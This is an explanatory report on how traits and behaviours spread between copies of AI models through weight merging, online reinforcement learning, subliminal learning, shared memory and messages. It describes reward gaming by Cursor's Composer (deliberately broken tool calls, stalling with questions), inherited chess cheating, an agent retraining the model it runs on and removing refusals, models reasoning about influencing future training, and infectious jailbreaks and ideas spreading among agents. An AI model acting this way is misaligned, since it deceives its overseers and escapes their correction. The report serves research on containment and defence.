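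Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest collaborative run of its kind. Macrocosmos has since announced a bigger one, with around a hundred billion weights, in *Orion-100B*. The company criticises the averaging approach because every participant has to hold the whole model, which for Covenant-72B meant renting hardware at about $50 an hour.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the biggest models of the time. Compute had been growing 20-fold a year for internet runs and fivefold a year for leading models. If both trends continued, which Epoch AI doubted, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. The leading companies have little reason to use the public internet, since they can connect their own data centres. According to *Distributed and Decentralised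 Training* (2025), they had already trained several leading models across more than one data centre.

In all these runs, the copies train on different parts of a body of text collected beforehand. The runs show that copies can train separately for hundreds of steps and still end up as one good model, but they don't test copies that have been doing different jobs for months.

### Merging models that trained apart

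The longer copies train apart, the more their common starting point matters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images and 240 updates, and then averaged each pair's weights. On the full set of training images, the averaged network did far worse than either original when the two had started from different random weights, but much better than either when they had started from the same ones.

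Much of the difference arises because the units inside a network have no fixed order. Suppose two networks each have one unit that detects vertical strokes, with incoming weights (1, 0), and one that detects horizontal strokes, with incoming weights (0, 1). If these units are in opposite positions in the two networks, the networks behave identically, but averaging their weights produces two units with weights (0.5, 0.5) that respond equally to both strokes. Copies that start from the same weights tend to keep their units in the same positions, at least for a while.

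Developers also merge finished models this way, usually variants that they fine-tuned from one checkpoint. Researchers call this "souping". Douillard and colleagues point out that it is the extreme case of DiLoCo, with a single synchronisation at the end, and consider it worse than synchronising along the way. McMahan and colleagues cite theory that, for simpler models, a single final average is in the worst case no better than what one participant could have learned alone. A company that let copies of its model learn at different workplaces for a year and then merged them once would be using the least reliable version of the method.

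Even when copies start from the same model, merging them can dilute a skill that only one copy learned. Lessons that change the same weight in opposite directions also interfere with each other, as they do when copies average gradients. Douillard and colleagues suspect that larger models suffer less from this interference. In their tests, using eight workers instead of one improved a model of 60 million weights by 4.3% and one of 400 million by 7.5%. However, they tested only three sizes and offer other explanations too.

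Each copy can also forget old skills before it is merged with the others, and the usual remedy is to keep training it on the old material. In the final phase of training Covenant-72B, for example, about a quarter of the data was ordinary web text, included for this reason. A copy learning at a customer's office would normally have none of its original training data.

Another option, called LoRA, is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting sticky notes in a book. The technique works for small changes, but turning a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

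### Robot fleets that share experience

A single robot gathers experience slowly, so robotics researchers began pooling it across robots early. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google ran between 6 and 14 robot arms for two months and trained one network on the arms' roughly 800,000 attempts to pick up objects. Another Google group had four arms learn together how to open doors.

The largest recent trial, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 two-armed robots. All the robots working on a task shared one policy, a model that turns camera images, joint positions and an instruction into movements. People first taught it by demonstration and by taking over when it made mistakes. The robots then worked on their own while operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the table.

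The robots send recordings of their attempts to a data centre, which trains the shared policy and returns it to the fleet, rather than averaging their weights. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of what the robot saw and its joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It then searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, typically keeps the ten closest matches, and trains more often on the actions around them. If one robot keeps failing to insert a charging plug, for example, the system trains the policy more on recordings of other robots that got the plug in from a similar position.

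The researchers tested the resulting policies on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 trials per task. The "before" figures are for the policy that people had taught.

| Task | Robots in the fleet | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
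| Screwing together a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

On the phone box, this means 118 successes out of 120 instead of 95. Averaged over the five tasks, the final policies did 16.7 percentage points better than people steering the robots by remote control. They also did 12.3 points better than a method that learned on a single robot, even though it had human corrections to learn from.

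Larger fleets generally did better, but every robot worked for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The trial therefore shows that 96 robots can collect experience much faster than one robot can, which is probably what matters to a company selling robots. It doesn't show that they learn more from each hour of experience. The test robots were also the same model as the others, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to different hardware.

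During the 96-robot run, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. Robots pick up new versions of the policy at different times, so several versions can be in use at once. Anyone investigating an accident would first have to find out which version the robot was running.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* trained a separate policy for each task. A somewhat earlier trial, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), used a single policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs that take three to five minutes. With 16 robots and people still stepping in to correct mistakes, the policy reached an average success rate of 95%, with the most improvement on the longest tasks.

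### Cursor's Composer: pooling in a product people use

Cursor applied the same idea to software that very large numbers of people use every day. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

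0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Each cycle of releasing a checkpoint and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code, so its behaviour is harder to score. Jackson and colleagues start each training cycle with billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current checkpoint. Software on the users' machines records how they respond, and the company converts those responses into rewards for the next update. Before releasing the new checkpoint, the company runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.

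The cycle is kept to about five hours because this kind of training works best on data from the model being trained, and a slower cycle would mean learning from the behaviour of an outdated version. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is still noisy and that they need large batches to make progress. Composer's copies don't drift apart as models on phones can in federated averaging, because their weights don't change while they work.

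Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. It tested Composer 1.5 inside Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. The agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. If these are relative changes, the new version would get about 97 dissatisfied messages for every 100 the old one got. Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes, margins of error, or how many cycles the gains took. The results support a modest improvement in a working product, which is far less than the system in Patel's forecast that learns every job in the economy.

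### Two bad habits that Composer learned

Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. It reads files and runs commands by writing requests in a fixed format, known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty for failing.

A simple example shows why broken calls raised the model's reward. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. A task with probability p of success then has an average score of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. On those tasks, the model does better by making a broken call, because the example is discarded and scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

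Composer's other habit was putting off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This was harder to recognise because asking such questions is good practice in moderation. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, but the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written, and nothing in the reward stopped it from continuing to ask. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the shift through monitoring and altered the reward until the share stabilised.

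Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such habits more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users complain when their work isn't done, and their complaints expose the trick. That argument is convincing for broken tool calls and needless questions, which annoy people immediately. It is much weaker for cases like the installer workaround. The build succeeds, the user is pleased and the edit stays in the code, so the unsafe setting would score as a success on every signal that Cursor describes. Monitoring would catch it only if somebody had thought to measure how often the agent turns off security checks.

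Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, since the user would be judging finished work. The company is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. If those versions had separate weights, both bad habits and useful lessons learned at one organisation would be less likely to reach the others.

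### How common learning from deployment is

Very few products update their models from everyday use, as Cursor does. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call their approach unusual and say that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid labelling and release a new model every few months. The legal and policy publication Lawfare also treats Cursor's Tab as an exception, and reports that no AI laboratory has released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, although several are trying to build one.

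The leading laboratories can still learn from their users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual arrangement, in which a company may collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, evaluate it and then release it. Lessons from deployment can reach every copy this way, but only in batches, and people test the model between batches. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* reports that continual learning is being introduced piece by piece. Customers can already adapt some models, for instance by using LoRA on Google's Gemini, but the changes don't reach the copies that other customers use.

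Outside testing depends on the pause between batches. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that when a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, the results remain valid until the next update. At Cursor's fastest pace, a two-week evaluation would end about 67 checkpoints after the one it began with.

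## Experiments on traits that pass unnoticed through training data

A developer that trains a new model on an older model's text can filter the text first. If its coding agent has learned to skip certificate checks, for instance, the developer can delete every transcript that contains the unsafe setting. This protects the new model only if models learn nothing from text beyond what a careful reader could find in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported experiments in which models did learn more. They told one model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls as well. The researchers called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in 2026.

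### A preference passed on through numbers

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. The researchers give a model an instruction such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue many short lists of numbers and to reply with numbers only.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything else.
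4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining replies. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, wording the question in many different ways.

Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 replies from a teacher model with a preference for cats. One student, trained with LoRA using the smallest possible set of extra weights, named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time. When the researchers let all the weights change, the student named the cat only 3% of the time. Direct questions can also fail to reveal the trait. Many students answered "Qwen", the name of their own model, but brought up the teacher's animal when asked for a short story.

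Training on numbers might shift a model's favourite animal for reasons unrelated to the teacher, so these studies need a control. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher without a favourite animal. Across five models, the chance that a student's answer began with the target animal rose by an average of 0.03 percentage points. When the teacher had the preference, the chance rose by 3.0 points on average, and by 9.1 points in the largest Qwen model. These effects are much smaller than 87%, partly because Yanagisawa and colleagues used fewer examples and averaged over the whole course of training.

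### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student share their starting weights, one small enough training step on any text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. This wording follows the restatement of their theorem by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

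The core of the proof is short. Let w₀ be the shared starting weights and w₀ + d the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. For some input, let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output per small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student learns by reducing half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its first step is

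s = ηJᵀJd.

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

d·s = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. The result is zero only when the teacher's change does not affect its outputs on that input. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a fuller version and show that the symmetry breaks down over many steps, although part of the pull towards the teacher remains.

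Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, a and b. The model's liking for owls is 3a + b, and it writes the number a + b. One training step on owls raises the teacher's a by 0.3 and its b by 0.1, which raises its liking for owls by 1.0 and its number by 0.4. The student is then trained only on the teacher's number. Gradient descent raises the student's number by 0.4 by adding 0.2 to each weight, which also raises its liking for owls by 0.8. The student has gained four-fifths of the teacher's increase from data that never mention owls. If the model had written a − 3b instead, the teacher's number would not have changed and the student would have learned nothing.

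The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, and it holds only close to the starting weights. Chauhan and Shah (2026) explored this in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, using a small network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no task. Their teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student trained only on random noise, learning to copy the teacher's spare outputs, yet it recognised 54.3% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%. Chauhan and Shah then raised the teacher's learning rate so that its weights moved further from the start. At one setting the teacher still read 94.8% of digits correctly, but its student read only 10.4%. The spare outputs contained almost as much information about the digits as before, but the student could no longer use it.

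How much of a trait passes to the student also depends on what the student copies. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a teacher had learned to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, and students copied only its answers on handwritten digits. A narrow, simple network passed on about 41% of the confusion. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on practically none, because the confusion barely affected how they handled digits.

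### Different base models

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original study. The two-weight example suggests why. In a model that started from different weights, the liking for owls might equal b − 2a. Adding 0.2 to each weight would then match the teacher's change in the number but lower the liking for owls by 0.2. Merging models by averaging their weights depends on a common starting point for much the same reason.

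Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a more specific explanation in language models. They recorded a model's internal activations with and without the instruction to love an animal, then took the average difference, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations made it favour the animal without any instruction. Removing the vector's direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers almost completely stopped the trait from passing to the student.

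The same vector also changes which numbers the model writes, as a side effect of how that particular model is built. A student with the same starting weights can predict the numbers better by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference. The side effect differs in other models, and vectors taken from a model called OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. Blank and colleagues could also forecast which traits would pass to students. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector didn't change the model's stated preference, and students didn't learn the preference.

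Conditions for subliminal learning are therefore nearly ideal between copies of one version, and also when the developer fine-tunes a new version from the same checkpoint. A model trained from scratch is much less likely to pick up traits this way, though Feng and colleagues measured weak transfer between different base models.

### How fragile the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer was strongest with a medium-sized set of extra weights and disappeared when training could change all the weights. Feng and colleagues dispute that a medium-sized set gives the strongest transfer. The best learning rate depends on the size of the set, and when they tuned it for each size, the smallest sets gave the strongest transfer.

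Across these experiments, full fine-tuning on a modest dataset passed on little of the trait. The preference did appear with more data, but full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more examples than training a very small LoRA. The examples had to be new, since repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. A large developer may have billions of tokens of its models' text, so the need for more data offers it little reassurance.

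The wording around a question can affect whether a trait appears as much as the training does. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test included the same instruction, and in 12.9% when it didn't, which is not much above the 8.9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and also found that some passed much better than others.

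A fragile effect helps containment because it is less likely to spread a trait by accident, but it also makes traits easier to miss, since a tester who changes the opening instruction may not see a trait that appears under the standard instruction.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

A favourite animal is harmless, but OODA Loop's *AI models may be accidentally (and secretly) learning each other’s bad behaviors* reports that models in the original study also passed on harmful attitudes, including calls for murder and the elimination of humanity. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether models could pass on more complicated traits.

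| Trait | What the student trained on | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a list of words | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 26.6–27.3% without the skilled teacher |
| Answering in French after a woman's name | Number lists | 23.5% of such prompts | 0.0% after a man's name |
| Cheating in a chess environment | Number lists | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

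The chess result is the most relevant to control. Researchers steered the teacher to cheat every time it played an opponent that it could beat only by tampering with the game. Its students were trained only on numbers it generated, yet they tried to cheat in more than half their games and won 43.2% of them. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered in random directions, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

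At each position in the number lists, the chess students trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens, which saved text wouldn't include. Dubiński and colleagues also taught a teacher an arbitrary mathematical function that couldn't have been in any model's earlier training data. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities partly learned the function, while students trained on its text learned only the format of the answers. A company that owns both models can easily use the probabilities, but someone who collects text from the internet can't. Letter counting, however, did pass through ordinary text, with only 11,000 answers.

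### Defences during training

Yanagisawa and colleagues reduced the effect by penalising a student model when its predictions moved away from those of the original model. They kept the penalty at full strength for the first third of training, then let it fade. When students trained on number lists, the average rise in animal preference fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. When they trained on worked mathematics problems, it fell from 3.32 points to 0.85, and their mathematics scores improved by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. The penalty reduced a Llama model's gain in mathematics more, by 7.3 points. It worked less well when applied late in training.

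Feng and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. When they penalised changes to the weights, students that had barely acquired the love of cats acquired it strongly. They suggest that a student under tight limits learns the simplest change that fits the data, and that a general liking for cats may be simpler than thousands of small adjustments to numbers. The results may conflict because the two teams mostly penalised different things. But in a related experiment that trained students on pairs of better and worse answers, Feng and colleagues found that keeping a student's predictions closer to the original model's also strengthened the trait. A developer can't assume that keeping a student close to its starting point is safe, and would have to test the penalty it plans to use.

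Several other defences require knowing what the trait is. The one in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), for example, limits the student's movement along a direction calibrated for the trait. Egan and colleagues try to avoid this requirement. They have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, train a separate student on each, and compare how the students' weights changed. The changes due to skills vary because the tasks call for different skills, but the changes due to the teacher's trait should be nearly the same in every student.

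The method scores each direction of weight change by dividing the average change by its variance. A skill that changes the weights by 1.0 on average with a variance of 1 scores 1, while a trait with an average of only 0.2 but a variance of 0.01 scores 20. The researchers then amplify the highest-scoring direction to see what the model starts talking about, and remove that direction if they don't like the result. In tests on one Qwen model, this recovered and suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of performance.

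The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. This assumption is reasonable for a love of cats, but a disposition to turn off certificate checks helps builds succeed, so the method might not separate it from the skill of building software.

### An agent that retrained its own model

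In all these experiments, a researcher decided what training took place. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment in which a coding agent made that decision. The security company used one copy of an open-weight model to power the coding agent and another to power an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. The application got every test query wrong at first. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training.

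The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, and tools for training and deploying a new version. It traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version. Since the agent ran on the same model, it had also replaced the model its own future instances would run on.

Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the full process of replacing the model. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had the weights and training tools, and less often when an obvious code change could fix the application. In further demonstrations, an updated model reproduced sensitive information without access to the original source, and retraining stopped a model from refusing certain requests. Both changes reached every service and agent that used the shared model.

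The experiment shows that an agent can turn a local repair into an update for every copy if somebody has given it the necessary access. Irregular built the system to make this possible, so the result doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary companies. The agent also chose its own training data, which would never have passed through a developer's usual filter. Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether changing the model is within an agent's task, and requiring separate approval before a retrained model goes into service.

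### Reasoning about future training

Irregular's agent changed its successors while trying to fix an application. Some models also reason explicitly about how their behaviour might affect later versions. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), by two researchers at the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes examples from transcripts of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. The model sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when choosing what to do. It did this unprompted, in test environments that didn't mention training or future models.

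Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, the model seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. They suspect that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning, and they want outside researchers to look for it throughout training.

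OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model, this time during reinforcement learning. In some cases the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce. In others it considered the possibility and went ahead anyway, or asked for its outputs to be left out of training.

None of this shows that a model can steer its successors. Højmark and Newman read evaluation transcripts, which a developer may never use for training. Even if a developer does, the update might reinforce something other than what the model intended. A direct test would be to train two later models, one with such transcripts and one without, and look for the intended difference. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a teacher that writes lists of numbers can pass on a preference without planning to.

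### What a check of the data can catch

Inspecting data still catches a lot. OpenAI could search its training examples for goblins, and the operator of a coding agent can search transcripts for the setting that skips certificate checks. But filters can miss even traits that leave readable signs. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a hidden trait survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. According to Feng and colleagues, later researchers found subtle hints in that data, which people and language models could often spot by reading. Better inspection might therefore have stopped the trait.

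Lists of numbers are harder to check, because even a reader who knows which trait to look for sees only numbers. Changing the text does not reliably prevent the trait from passing. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts and mixing data from several teachers weakened the effect, but Yanagisawa and colleagues found that the preference still passed in many cases after paraphrasing.

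A record of which model wrote such text is more useful than another filter. If a developer learns that one version had a dangerous habit, it can keep everything that version wrote, even text with no visible connection to the habit, out of the training data for models with the same starting weights. It can also have a model with a different base write the replacement data, which makes subliminal transfer less likely but not impossible. Neither precaution helps with a habit that nobody has noticed. To find one, the developer has to test the new model's behaviour under the same opening instructions that users will get, and compare it with that of a model trained on another teacher's data.

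## Experiments on spread through messages and shared memory

Messages and notes can spread a problem within seconds, while a hidden trait passes between models only when somebody trains one on the other's output. People can usually read the text, so they have a better chance of catching the problem, but only if they read it before the next copy does. Researchers have measured what agents gain from sharing text, how quickly unwanted content spreads through a group, and how well several defences work.

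### What agents gain from a shared memory

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave web-browsing tasks to teams of four agents running GPT-4o. Each agent could take only one kind of action, such as clicking or filling in forms. In one design, the agents had no coordinator and messaged each other directly. They completed 34 of 42 ordinary tasks (81.0%) when their memories were private, and 41 (97.6%) when every agent could see what the others had done, observed and reasoned.

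Much of that gain made up for a weakness of the design. A single agent with all the tools completed 92.9% of the same tasks, and a team with a coordinator reached 97.6% without any shared memory. On 50 coding tasks, sharing raised the success rate from 54% to 62% in teams without a coordinator but lowered it from 48% to 38% in teams with one. A shared memory probably helps most when agents would otherwise not know what the others are doing. If a coordinator already tells them, the full history may only give them more text to read.

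### Passing internal state instead of text

Copies can also share latent representations, a network's internal numbers, instead of words. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) shared the cache that a model builds token by token as it reads. Both models read the same question. A small trained network then converts the sender's cache into the receiver's format and merges it with the receiver's own cache, and the receiver answers from the result.

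For comparison, the researchers had the sender write out an analysis for the receiver to read. With two models of about half a billion weights each, writing the analysis took 1.3 seconds and merging the caches 0.09 seconds. Using caches instead of text cut the total time per question from 1.6 seconds to 0.45. Across three senders, the receiver's accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher with caches than with text.

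Fu and colleagues also tested two copies of one model. Averaged over four sets of exam questions, the receiving copy got 46.4% right, compared with 41.5% for the same model fine-tuned to answer alone. When the sender was a different model, the receiver got 48.0%. Both copies had read the same question, so the sender had no facts that the receiver lacked, and the improvement presumably came from the extra processing. The experiment didn't test the more important case for copies of an AI system, in which the sender has read something the receiver hasn't. Its largest models had only 14 billion weights.

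In another test, which is more relevant to containment, they had a model read some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the part of the cache that belonged to the examples. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when nothing was deleted. The cache for the question had therefore retained about four-fifths of the examples' benefit.

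If an operator deletes an unsafe instruction from the text but lets copies reuse a cache computed while it was present, the instruction may still have some influence on them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result, in which a model that reused a cache sometimes made different decisions from one that read the same visible text afresh. To be safe, the operator would have to discard the cache and recompute it from the cleaned text.

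### How fast something spreads

Suppose a share p of the agents in a large group have picked up some item, such as the installer workaround. These carriers pass it on at a rate β. They also lose it at a rate γ, for instance because their contexts end or somebody corrects them. A message creates a new carrier only when it goes from an agent that has the item to one that doesn't, so new carriers appear in proportion to p(1 − p). This gives a standard model of an epidemic:

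dp/dt = βp(1 − p) − γp.

While few agents have the item, 1 − p is close to 1, so the share grows at a rate of about (β − γ)p. The threshold is therefore β = γ. If β is less than γ, the average carrier passes the item to fewer than one other agent before losing it, and the item dies out. If β is greater than γ, the share grows exponentially at first and levels off at 1 − γ/β.

Exponential spread is easy to miss early on. If the number of copies carrying an item doubles every hour, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten hours and 1,048,576 after twenty. In a fleet of about a million copies, only about a thousandth have the item after ten hours, and half receive it in the last hour. Actual spread would take somewhat longer, because later messages increasingly go to copies that already have the item.

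A shared store works differently because its readers don't need to meet a carrier. If copies without the item read the store at a rate r, then

dp/dt = r(1 − p) − γp,

and the share levels off at r/(r + γ). This equation has no threshold. As long as the entry stays in the store and copies keep reading it, some of them will have it, however quickly they forget.

| Rate of passing on or reading, divided by rate of loss | Final share through messages | Final share through a store |
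|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The store is also faster at the start. If every copy reads it at the beginning of an hourly session, one entry reaches a million copies within an hour, while messages would take twenty hours or more. But a store is easier to clean. Deleting the entry sets r to zero, and the number of carriers falls from then on. Messages have no central entry to delete, and above the threshold a single missed carrier can start the spread again. A copy may also read an entry and then send it on, so the operator would have to deal with both the store and the messages.

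Real memory stores can spread information between agents almost instantly. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them built. Saving an entry took about 1.8 seconds, and other agents could then find it after a median of 0.83 seconds, roughly the time one search takes. Agents in the same group found new entries in 117 of 120 attempts. The other three failed because the search ranked similar entries higher, which suggests that a crowded store slows spread a little by accident.

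### A million simulated agents

The best-known test of exponential spread is *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which simulated up to a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that handles images and text. In each round, the program randomly paired all the agents, with one asking a question and the other answering. The asking agent chose an image from its album and sent it with the question, and the answering agent saved the image in its own album. The researchers planted an altered image that caused agents to produce a specified harmful sentence and to keep choosing that image.

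Only the asking agent could pass the image on, so the spread term in the equation is halved to βp(1 − p)/2, and the threshold for spread is β = 2γ. In the million-agent simulation, the harmful behaviour reached nearly every agent after 27 to 31 rounds.

The researchers used the single image mentioned in the paper's title throughout, but they started the largest run with 1,024 carriers to save computing time. According to their equation, starting from one carrier would have added 2 ln 1,024, or about 14 rounds, with perfect transmission and no recovery. Runs with 256 agents did start from one carrier, and nearly all the agents produced the harmful sentence by round 24.

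These conditions helped the image spread. Every agent talked to another agent chosen at random in every round, nobody monitored the conversations, and an agent recovered only when newer images pushed the altered one out of its album. Smaller albums slowed the spread. With the weakest alteration that usually worked, 54% of agents were producing the sentence in round 16 when albums held two images, compared with 78% when they held ten. Mixing agents that ran two different models didn't stop the spread, although the researchers had designed the image in that test to work on both.

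Gu and colleagues also planted text instructions, which infected no agents. In some of the failed image runs, the image kept spreading from album to album, but few of the agents carrying it produced the harmful sentence. An operator who watched only for harmful outputs would have thought the problem was over.

### Ideas that spread through ordinary conversation

LLaVA-1.5 is far weaker than the models that companies now use as agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, using only text, to see whether an agent that had adopted an idea could persuade other agents to adopt it and pass it on.

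In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One started with instructions to promote an idea and could act only by sending messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. An idea about the welfare of AI systems spread in nearly all the models. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When the first agent could reach only one teammate, who had to convince the rest, infection rates were low.

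Some Gemini agents abandoned their coding work for the new cause. They wrote files meant to keep the cause going and discussed "purging" teammates who hadn't joined. In 1 of 20 trials, they also sent commands to the cloud service they were running on.

The other experiment tested how ideas spread along longer chains of agents. Two agents met briefly, and the program then wiped their contexts, so an agent that picked up an idea kept it only if it had saved it to a file. If agents with the idea pass it to a fraction q of the agents they meet, the idea keeps spreading when each of them meets more than 1/q others.

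The value of q depended heavily on which file the agent saved the idea in. Agents that saved it in the file that the program loads into their standing instructions converted 55% of the agents they met, so two meetings each would be enough for the idea to keep spreading. Those that saved it elsewhere converted 17%, mostly because they never brought the idea up again after waking, and would need about six meetings each. An operator could therefore slow the spread considerably, without reading any messages, by stopping agents from editing their own standing instructions.

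The content often changed as it spread. An idea about the dominance of American technology turned into one about the computer system the agents were running on, and it kept spreading just as well. A filter that searched for the original wording would have missed the later versions.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested instructions to carry out an action, ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always resisted and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always did, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task to do spread the instructions less, often because they focused on the task and failed to pass them on.

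These differences between models matter more for a fleet of copies than for a mixed population. A message that works on one copy will probably work on many, but if the model is resistant, the fleet may stop the message entirely. An average infection rate across several models therefore doesn't describe spread in a fleet that runs on only one.

### When the request itself is harmful

If the whole team will work on a harmful request, an attacker doesn't need a message that spreads. Hagag and colleagues gave their browser teams 100 such requests and counted how many each team completed. Full shared memory raised the completion rate from 35% to 45% for Llama 70B and from 37% to 41% for a Qwen model, but lowered it from 3% to 1% for GPT-5.4. Their explanation is that the shared history helps a well-trained model recognise what the team is really doing, but gives a less careful model details it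 can use to carry on.

That explanation is plausible, but with 100 requests, chance could account for either change. GPT-4o, the model tested most thoroughly, showed no general pattern. Of the six combinations of task and team design, one consistently improved with more sharing, two got worse and three showed no clear trend. In coding teams, for example, shared memory reduced harmful completions from 20.6% to 15.0% when there was no coordinator, but raised them from 17.5% to 23.8% when there was one.

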